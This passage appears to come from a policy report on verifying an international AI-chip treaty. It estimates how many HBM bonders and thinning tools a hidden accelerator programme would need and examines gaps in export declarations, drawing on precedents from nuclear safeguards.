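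Public figures on shipments are poor. According to an abstract from MarketPublishers, which advertises market research, 152 thermocompression bonders for HBM were sold in 2024, at about $1.2 million each. Sales have probably grown since then. In March 2026, Hanmi expected sales of more than 250 billion won a quarter from the spring onwards, according to ZDNet Korea. That is very roughly $700 million a year, or nearly 600 bonders at $1.2 million each. Hanmi also sells other machines and parts, so the actual number of bonders must be lower.

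These figures include domestic sales, which would need no export declaration. If half of the 150 to 600 bonders were exported, supplier states would report 75 to 300 a year. The draft entry also covers bonders for processors, and hybrid bonders might add several dozen. A total of 100 to 500 exported bonders a year seems a reasonable guess. Because some lines would list several machines, there might be only a few hundred declarations, fewer than the roughly 800 chemical transfers that the OPCW compares each year.

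Thinning tools could easily outnumber bonders. If toolmakers exported 1,000 thinning tools a year that met the entry, and that number is a guess, most of the verification body's files would be about grinders, mostly in factories with no connection to AI.

### How few bonders a hidden programme would need

Consider a government that wants to package 100,000 accelerators a year, meaning finished AI chips with processor and memory in one package. That would be about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If each accelerator has eight memory stacks of twelve chips, the plant has to place:

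100,000 × 8 × 12 = 9.6 million memory chips

A bonder that runs 70 percent of the time works 6,132 hours a year. The number of bonders needed is the number of placements a year divided by the product of hours worked, chips placed per hour and the share of stacks that work. At 1,000 chips an hour, the plant needs 1.6 bonders if every stack works, or 2.6 if 60 percent do. At a cautious 300 an hour, those figures rise to 5.2 and 8.7.

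Most published speeds are above 300 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* gives 500 to 1,000 an hour for an advanced thermocompression bonder, and Besi rates its own at up to 1,000.

Besi advertises speeds of up to 2,000 chips an hour for its hybrid bonders, but this is a "dry cycle" figure, which normally means the machine goes through its movements without bonding. Tom's Hardware gives about 1,600 placements an hour for Kinex. An older article, SemiAnalysis' *Packaging Developments from ECTC*, says Besi's speed dropped below 1,000 chips an hour when the machine had to be accurate to even 1 micrometre. Newer machines may be faster at that accuracy, but a plant that relied on the advertised speed could produce less than planned.

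No comparable figure is available for placing HBM chips before mass reflow. Ordinary flip-chip bonders place 3,000 to 10,000 chips an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. Stacking thin memory chips precisely is presumably slower, so the table uses the flip-chip speeds as an upper limit.

| Method | Chips per hour | Bonders if all stacks work | Bonders if 60% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious assumption | 300 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
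| Thermocompression, slower | 500 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Thermocompression, faster | 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Hybrid, older estimate | 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Hybrid, Kinex | 1,600 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hybrid, advertised maximum | 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Mass reflow at flip-chip speed, slower | 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mass reflow at flip-chip speed, faster | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The 60 percent yield must remain an assumption because manufacturers keep their yields secret. Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack* reports that SK hynix would not disclose its hybrid bonding yield even as it announced progress. If one bad joint ruins a stack and failures are independent, a 60 percent yield for twelve-chip stacks means that about 95.8 percent of placements succeed.

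If a less skilled plant succeeded in 90 percent of placements, only 28 percent of its stacks would be good. It would still need only 5.5 bonders, each placing 1,000 chips an hour, but it would use 34 million memory chips instead of 9.6 million. Lack of skill would therefore strain the plant's supply of memory chips long before its supply of bonders.

The plant must then join each processor to its eight stacks. With one processor per package, this adds 900,000 placements, which would take up about 30% of the capacity of one bonder making 500 placements an hour. A government that had already diverted finished HBM stacks could therefore manage with one bonder and a spare.

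The minimum speed of 100 chips an hour in the draft entries comes from the same calculation. A plant that bought only machines just below that speed would need at least 16 of them, or 27 at a 60 percent yield. Running that many slow machines would be awkward, but a determined government could do it.

**Thinning.** If a memory wafer yields about 500 chips of HBM size, again an assumption, 9.6 million chips would require 19,200 wafers. Accretech's *Fully Automatic High Rigid Triple Axis Grinder* gives a planned speed of about 35 wafers an hour while removing 748 micrometres in three stages. A standard 300-millimetre wafer starts at about 775 micrometres, so about 27 micrometres would remain.

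At that speed, one grinder could thin all 19,200 wafers in about 23 days of continuous work. At a 60 percent stack yield, the plant would need 32,000 wafers, which would take the grinder 38 days. The plant would also have to thin the interposers and the chips at the bottom of each stack, but one grinder should still be enough. Running 70 percent of the time for a year, it could thin the memory for more than a million accelerators.

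Three thermocompression bonders would cost less than $4 million and make up 2 percent of the 152 that MarketPublishers counts for 2024. Nine would make up 6 percent. The verification body could therefore account for 98 percent of a year's bonder sales and still miss enough bonders for the programme, which would need only one thinning tool.

A government might also be able to package chips secretly without any machines going missing. A large packaging company with 100 declared bonders could set aside 3 percent of their working time for secret orders, and every serial number would still match the declarations.

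These are minimum figures for two kinds of machine. A working line also needs experienced engineers and a supply of processors and memory that inspectors might notice. If the finished accelerators used as much power as Nvidia's H100s, they would need around 100 megawatts in total. Satellites could probably detect them unless the government spread them over many sites.

### The chance that every export stays undeclared

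If a hidden plant needs only a few bonders, it matters how likely all of them are to escape declaration. Suppose it imports *n* machines in separate shipments. Each shipment has a probability *p* of appearing in an export declaration, regardless of what happens to the others. The probability that one shipment stays hidden is 1 − *p*, so the probability that they all do is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

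If exporters have a 50 percent chance of declaring each machine, three machines will all stay hidden 12.5 percent of the time, and nine will all stay hidden 0.2 percent of the time. If the chance of declaration is 90 percent, three machines will all stay hidden 0.1 percent of the time.

If exporters reported bonders as reliably as Schedule 1 chemicals, about 95 percent of the time, the chance that three separate shipments would all go unreported would be about 1 in 8,000. The true reporting rate for chemicals could be lower, because the OPCW's count omits transfers that neither side declared.

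The formula works for honest mistakes, such as a lost form or a mistyped model number, but not for deliberate evasion, because one decision can hide every machine. If Ruritania's government agrees to help the buyer, it will leave out all the shipments, so the omissions are not independent. The buyer can also order all three bonders in one consignment, which reduces *n* to 1, or choose the supplier country with the most careless officials.

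A better model adds a probability *q* that the exporting government is helping the buyer and hides everything. The chance that all the machines stay hidden then becomes:

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 20 percent and *p* is 95 percent, the chance that the machines stay hidden is about 20 percent, whether there are three or thirty. More care by honest officials would barely change it. Nobody can measure *q* in advance, and it would probably be higher when the buyer is an ally.

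Serial numbers would give the verification body some protection against this. If Ruritania's declarations skipped from Northgate bonder NM3-0417 to NM3-0421, inspectors could ask about the three in between. To hide them, Ruritania would also need Northgate to renumber its machines or falsify its production records. But the gap might be innocent, because Northgate could have sold those three bonders to a factory in Ruritania, which would not require an export declaration.

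## Tools that export declarations would miss

A whole packaging line could consist of machines that no supplier had to declare. The three bonders missing from Northgate's serial numbers may be examples, if they never left Ruritania. A government could buy such machines from a local toolmaker, keep ones it owned before the treaty began, move them out of a declared factory, or order them from a country outside the treaty.

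### Machines made and used in the same country

South Korea has the leading makers of HBM bonders and two of the three companies that make the memory, so many machines go from one Korean factory to another. Samsung has bought most of its thermocompression bonders for HBM from its subsidiary SEMES, according to ZDNet Korea's *Samsung Evaluates HBM TC Bonder with ASMPT*. Those machines never cross a border or leave the Samsung group.

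One manufacturer can sell far more bonders in a year than a hidden programme needs. Hanwha Semitech sold more than 90 billion won ($68 million) of one thermocompression model in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Hanwha Semitech unveils 2nd-generation hybrid bonder*. At about $1.2 million a machine, that is between fifty and sixty bonders, and nine or fewer could supply a secret line. If they all went to Korean memory plants, export declarations would include none of them.

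TrendForce reports that LG Electronics has also started developing hybrid bonders, so domestic supply may grow. But Samsung is looking abroad as well. By April 2026 it had finished demonstration tests of an ASMPT bonder and planned to try one on a production line. It may never place an order, but if it did, the machines would come from ASMPT's plants in other countries and appear in export declarations. The suppliers' prices would then partly determine how much of Samsung's equipment the verification body knew about.

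In the nuclear system, Annex I covers this gap by requiring states to declare certain kinds of domestic manufacturing. Goodman and Stern note that it defines all but one of these activities partly by reference to an item on Annex II. An AI treaty could do the same in one line, by requiring states to declare any factory that makes a bonder on the export list. This would take little work, since there are about a dozen important toolmakers in the world.

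It is harder to find out where the machines go. Annex I requires a state to declare a factory's scale of operations but not its customers. The IAEA can manage without customer information because very few customers have a use for a centrifuge, and a state has to declare any enrichment plant it runs. Bonders have many more kinds of buyer, so the verification body would need a delivery report for each machine sold domestically, giving its serial number and address as an export declaration does. Together, the delivery reports and export declarations would account for every serial number in Northgate's series, so a gap would no longer have an innocent explanation.

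Domestic reports would be weaker evidence than export declarations, though, because the same government would be responsible for both the seller and the buyer. Visits to toolmakers would therefore be essential, and China might want them anyway to check exports. South Korea might accept the visits more readily if its memory makers' foreign rivals had to accept them too.

### Machines made in China

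Domestic manufacture matters most in China, because other countries would most want to check China and because Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace imports. *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the country's largest equipment makers are buying their way into the field. American controls limit China's access to the tools that make smaller transistors, and analysts see denser stacking as one of the few ways left for China to narrow the performance gap.

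Chinese companies often announce new packaging tools, but there is much less evidence that factories use them in volume, and that evidence varies by type of tool.

The evidence on **thermocompression bonders** is the weakest, and it is getting old. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) reports EE Times China's judgement that China had only one domestic contender, PrecisioNext's Loong series. The Loong was unproven in mass production and supported only a few processes, such as the film method that Samsung uses. EE Times China also thought that losing Hanmi's machines could hurt Chinese yields enough to raise the cost of each memory wafer by nearly 30 percent. That estimate would make little sense if China had a good substitute of its own.

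The halt in shipments was only a rumour, and by March 2026 Hanmi was preparing to supply the Chinese and Taiwanese foundries that had asked for its tools, according to ZDNet Korea. So at least some Chinese buyers still wanted imported machines. The Loong may not have been ready, but it could also have worked and the buyers simply preferred a better machine.

**Hybrid bonders.** Chinese makers claim much more here. Naura, the country's largest toolmaker, launched a machine in March 2026 that places single chips on a 300-millimetre wafer. *China's Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (Yicai Global) reports, based on Naura's half-year accounts, that a client has finished verifying the machine and that Naura has mass orders for it. *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Speed Up Localisation from Front End to Back End* (Park, 2026) summarises the same accounts more cautiously,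 saying that the machine has reached the customer-use stage. Even mass orders would not establish that a factory is producing good stacks every day.

In October Naura agreed to pay 405 million yuan for Nuohe Jianwei, a Beijing startup that makes hybrid bonders for HBM and other stacked chips. The startup has repeat orders but no mass production, and it lost 29.9 million yuan ($4.5 million) in 2025. Naura already has its own hybrid bonder, and it seems unlikely that it would pay this much for a second if the first did everything customers wanted, although it may have just wanted the engineers.

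Piotech, another Chinese toolmaker, makes the boldest claim. Its chairman said in September that its products related to hybrid bonding were already in large-scale mass production, according to CNFOL's *Piotech's Lü Guangquan: Hybrid Bonding Products in Large-Scale Mass Production* (2026). Those products could include machines that prepare surfaces before another machine joins them. YMTC uses hybrid bonding for flash memory, so a Chinese toolmaker could also sell plenty of this equipment without anyone using it to stack HBM. In October, an expert quoted in Eastmoney's *Localisation of Hybrid Bonding Equipment Enters the Fast Lane* (2026) still put Besi's share of the world market at about 70 percent.

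**Thinning tools.** Chinese suppliers have advanced furthest in polishing. Park reports that Hwatsing, a specialist in chemical-mechanical polishers, has supplied some advanced models to the HBM production line of a major Chinese memory maker, which is stronger evidence than a product launch. Hwatsing's new thinning tool for advanced memory is much less proven, since the first one shipped only in the first half of 2026. But a hidden plant would need just one such tool, so a single shipment matters more here than in a study of market shares.

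Beijing also appears to be steering chipmakers towards local equipment. *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, cites three people familiar with the matter. They said companies seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show, through procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. Officials typically reject applications that fall short, but they allow some flexibility when supplies are tight and relax the rule for advanced production lines. One source said officials eventually want plants to use only domestic equipment.

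Since Beijing has not published the rule, outsiders can't tell whether "half" means half the machines or half their cost, or whether the rule covers plants that only package chips. HBM lines might well count as advanced and get an exemption. But if the rule applied to a new plant with forty bonders, and "half" meant half of each type of machine, twenty of the bonders would never appear in an export declaration.

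The nuclear system covers countries that build their own equipment through manufacturing declarations under Annex I and through material accounting. The declarations would carry over to packaging tools if China agreed to them, but its existing Protocol gives little assurance that it would. Material accounting has no equivalent until somebody counts processors and memory stacks.

Public records would help a little. Naura is listed on a stock exchange and reports on its products twice a year. Chinese procurement data are also partly public, and Reuters used them to count 421 orders by state-affiliated bodies for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025. Analysts could count orders for bonders in the same way and compare the total with China's declarations. Orders for a secret line would presumably not go out to public tender, but if a toolmaker sold many more machines than its known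 customers had bought, that would at least be a reason to ask about the difference.

### Machines installed before reporting begins

Export declarations record additions to a country's equipment. To turn them into a total, the verification body would need to know how many machines were there already:

machines now = machines at the start + made at home + imported − exported − scrapped

Suppose Exportania tells the verification body that it has 100 bonders on the day the treaty takes effect. Inspectors think the true figure could be ten higher or lower. Over the next year, everybody reports every change correctly.

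| | If Exportania began with 100 | If it began with 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at the start | 100 | 110 |
| Made at home | +10 | +10 |
| Imported | +12 | +12 |
| Exported | −4 | −4 |
| Scrapped | −3 | −3 |
| Machines now | 115 | 125 |

At the end of the year, inspectors visit the declared factories and find 115 bonders, which matches the records. But if Exportania began with 110, it has ten more bonders somewhere else that the import data did not reveal, even though the data were exact. Ten bonders are enough for a secret line even under the cautious assumptions.

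Better import data would not help much either. If errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. With an error of 10 in the starting count and 1 in the imports, it is √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. Perfect import reports would reduce it only to 10, whereas cutting the error in the starting count to 1 would reduce it to about 1.4. The verification body should therefore put far more of its early effort into the first inventory than into improving quarterly reports.

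Waiting would solve the problem only slowly, because the ten hidden tools would remain part of the gap between recorded and actual stocks until they wore out or became useless. A change in technology, such as HBM moving to hybrid bonding, might speed this up, but older bonders can still make older AI chips.

Governments would also have time to enlarge the gap before the treaty started, because negotiations take years and attract attention. China may have done something similar with lithography machines. McGuire (2025) told a committee of the US Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that China bought 90 of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. He calls this stockpiling, but he was arguing for tighter controls, and some of the purchases may reflect a growing industry. Still, buying early was clearly possible. Bonders are much cheaper than lithography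 machines, and thirty extra ones would cost less than $40 million.

The IAEA has dealt with uncertain starting inventories of nuclear material before. In 1991 South Africa accepted comprehensive safeguards after secretly building six nuclear bombs and taking them apart. Inspectors spent about two years going through the old operating records of its enrichment plants to see whether the declared uranium matched what the plants could have produced. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times.

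Only the South African method would work well for packaging tools. A bonder leaves nothing like the traces in the North Korean samples, but its maker has sales records. HBM is little more than a decade old, and few companies make the bonders, so supplier states could file one historical declaration listing every relevant machine they had exported since 2013. Toolmakers' service records could show which machines were still working and where. China seems to have made few bonders itself until recently, which is a reason to file the declaration soon, while imports still account for most of the bonders there.

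Licence files would be a poor substitute for the companies' records. The Tech Portal reports that the US government has given TSMC an annual licence to bring American tools into its plant in Nanjing, China, without a separate request for each shipment. Samsung and SK hynix have similar approvals for their Chinese plants. So the government may not have a document for every machine, even where it requires a licence. Toolmakers might also have thrown away old paperwork or lost track of machines sold through distributors. A historical declaration would therefore give inspectors only a minimum number of bonders to look for.

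### Machines that move after delivery

Moving a bonder between factories in the same country does not change any term in the balance equation, so the national total remains correct even though the machine is no longer at the factory inspectors know about. Inspectors would need to count the machines at each factory to notice the move.

Companies can make such moves hard to follow even between neighbouring plants. McGuire says that some chip plants affiliated with Huawei are not on the American blacklist but stand across the street from plants that are. He warns that equipment sold to an unlisted plant could end up in a listed one, and prefers controls on a whole country partly because they leave fewer chances for diversion inside it. A declaration scheme would have the opposite problem, because a whole-country total is easy to calculate from export reports but does not show which plant has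 a given machine.

Nuclear suppliers rely partly on promises from buyers. Under the NSG's guidelines, a buyer of Trigger List equipment must promise that anyone it passes the equipment to will give the same assurances it gave. If the equipment crosses another border, the reselling state must also declare a new export if it has a Protocol. Moves inside the country need no new declaration, but the IAEA can use its uranium accounts instead.

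The promise could easily be extended to bonders but, like the draft declaration's resale notice, it would depend on the buyer's honesty. Inspectors could reduce this risk by visiting a random sample of declared bonders each year. If a factory had moved 5 of its 100 bonders, a random sample of 20 would have about a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the missing five, and a sample of 45 would have about a 95 percent chance. These visits would be more routine than the Additional Protocol allows, so the treaty would need to provide for them.

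A false claim of scrapping could also remove a machine from the declarations, and Baker's suggestion that inspectors watch the destruction would make sense for bonders too. Dismantling a machine may not be enough, because its parts can be reused. Chinese scientists in Shenzhen reportedly completed a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in early 2025, and The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push* says that former ASML engineers assembled it with components from the secondary market. A prototype is far from a production machine, but a bonder is much simpler than an extreme ultraviolet machine, and a buyer of "scrapped" bonders might only need to reassemble them.

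### Machines shipped from elsewhere, or in parts

Besi's factories in Malaysia show why a company's nationality is a poor guide to who will report its sales. US export controls had the same problem. Until December 2024, according to McGuire, overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers could sell certain equipment to blacklisted Chinese plants without a licence, even though their parent companies could not.

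Production can also move after a treaty is signed. United Daily News reports that a subsidiary of the Taiwanese toolmaker Grand Process Technology has become the agent for a Japanese company's bonders, and that the group wants to bring the technology to Taiwan in stages. If the group built the bonders there, Japan would have no export of a finished machine to declare. Taiwan would have to report any later sale of the machines abroad under whatever special arrangement the treaty made for Taiwan.

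The best-known case of nuclear supply from unexpected places is the network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He and his associates later sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya wanted about 10,000 centrifuges. The network ordered parts for them from workshops in several countries, rather than buying the centrifuges from an established nuclear exporter, and shipped many of the parts through Dubai.

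One of the workshops belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering in Shah Alam, Malaysia. Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that the company had a contract worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) and had sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Scomi said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, Western intelligence agencies had the BBC China, a German-owned ship, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

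Malaysia had no duty to tell the IAEA about these exports. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement covered nuclear material, and the centrifuge parts contained none. It did not sign an Additional Protocol until November 2005, two years after the seizure. It was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the IAEA's scheme for reporting equipment was voluntary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade Malaysia to supply specialised nuclear equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards applied to the material involved. But Goodman and Stern note that even under the exporters' own interpretation of that rule, a government should get assurances from the buyer's government and does not have to inform the IAEA.

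A Protocol might not have exposed the shipments anyway. To declare them, Malaysian officials would have had to recognise the parts as centrifuge components, and the manufacturer said it had not done so. The paperwork showed a customer in Dubai. Annex I lists the manufacture of rotor tubes and the assembly of centrifuges, but the Malaysian workshop, as far as is publicly known, made other parts. Turkey already had a Protocol in force when workshops there supplied motors and electrical equipment for the Libyan order, and no Turkish declaration is publicly known to have exposed this supply.

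A finished bonder has a model number and costs over a million dollars, so a Malaysian official would recognize it, and Malaysia's membership of the treaty would close much of the gap in export declarations. The treaty could encourage countries to join by requiring members to buy listed machines only from other members. Besi and ASMPT want to sell to the large chipmakers, so they would presumably press the governments of the countries where they manufacture to join.

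Parts are more like the Khan case, because a buyer could order precision stages, heaters and cameras from separate contractors, each of which might believe it was supplying a medical-device company. China's toolmakers already depend on foreign components. McGuire names Japan and the United States as the two largest suppliers, and says that toolmakers often design their machines to take competing parts from different vendors. Allied governments place few restrictions on sales of parts to Chinese toolmakers, so a bonder assembled in Beijing may contain many imported parts that nobody had to declare.

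Annex II lists many centrifuge components as well as complete machines, and a treaty could do the same for bonders by listing complete bonding heads and the units that align one chip with another. Adding every motor and camera would produce far more reports than anyone could use. Even the short list would need a rule for spares, since ordinary factories replace worn heads. Orders for spares could also help reveal undeclared bonders, wherever they had come from. For example, a factory that had declared four bonders but bought replacement heads for nine would need to explain the difference.
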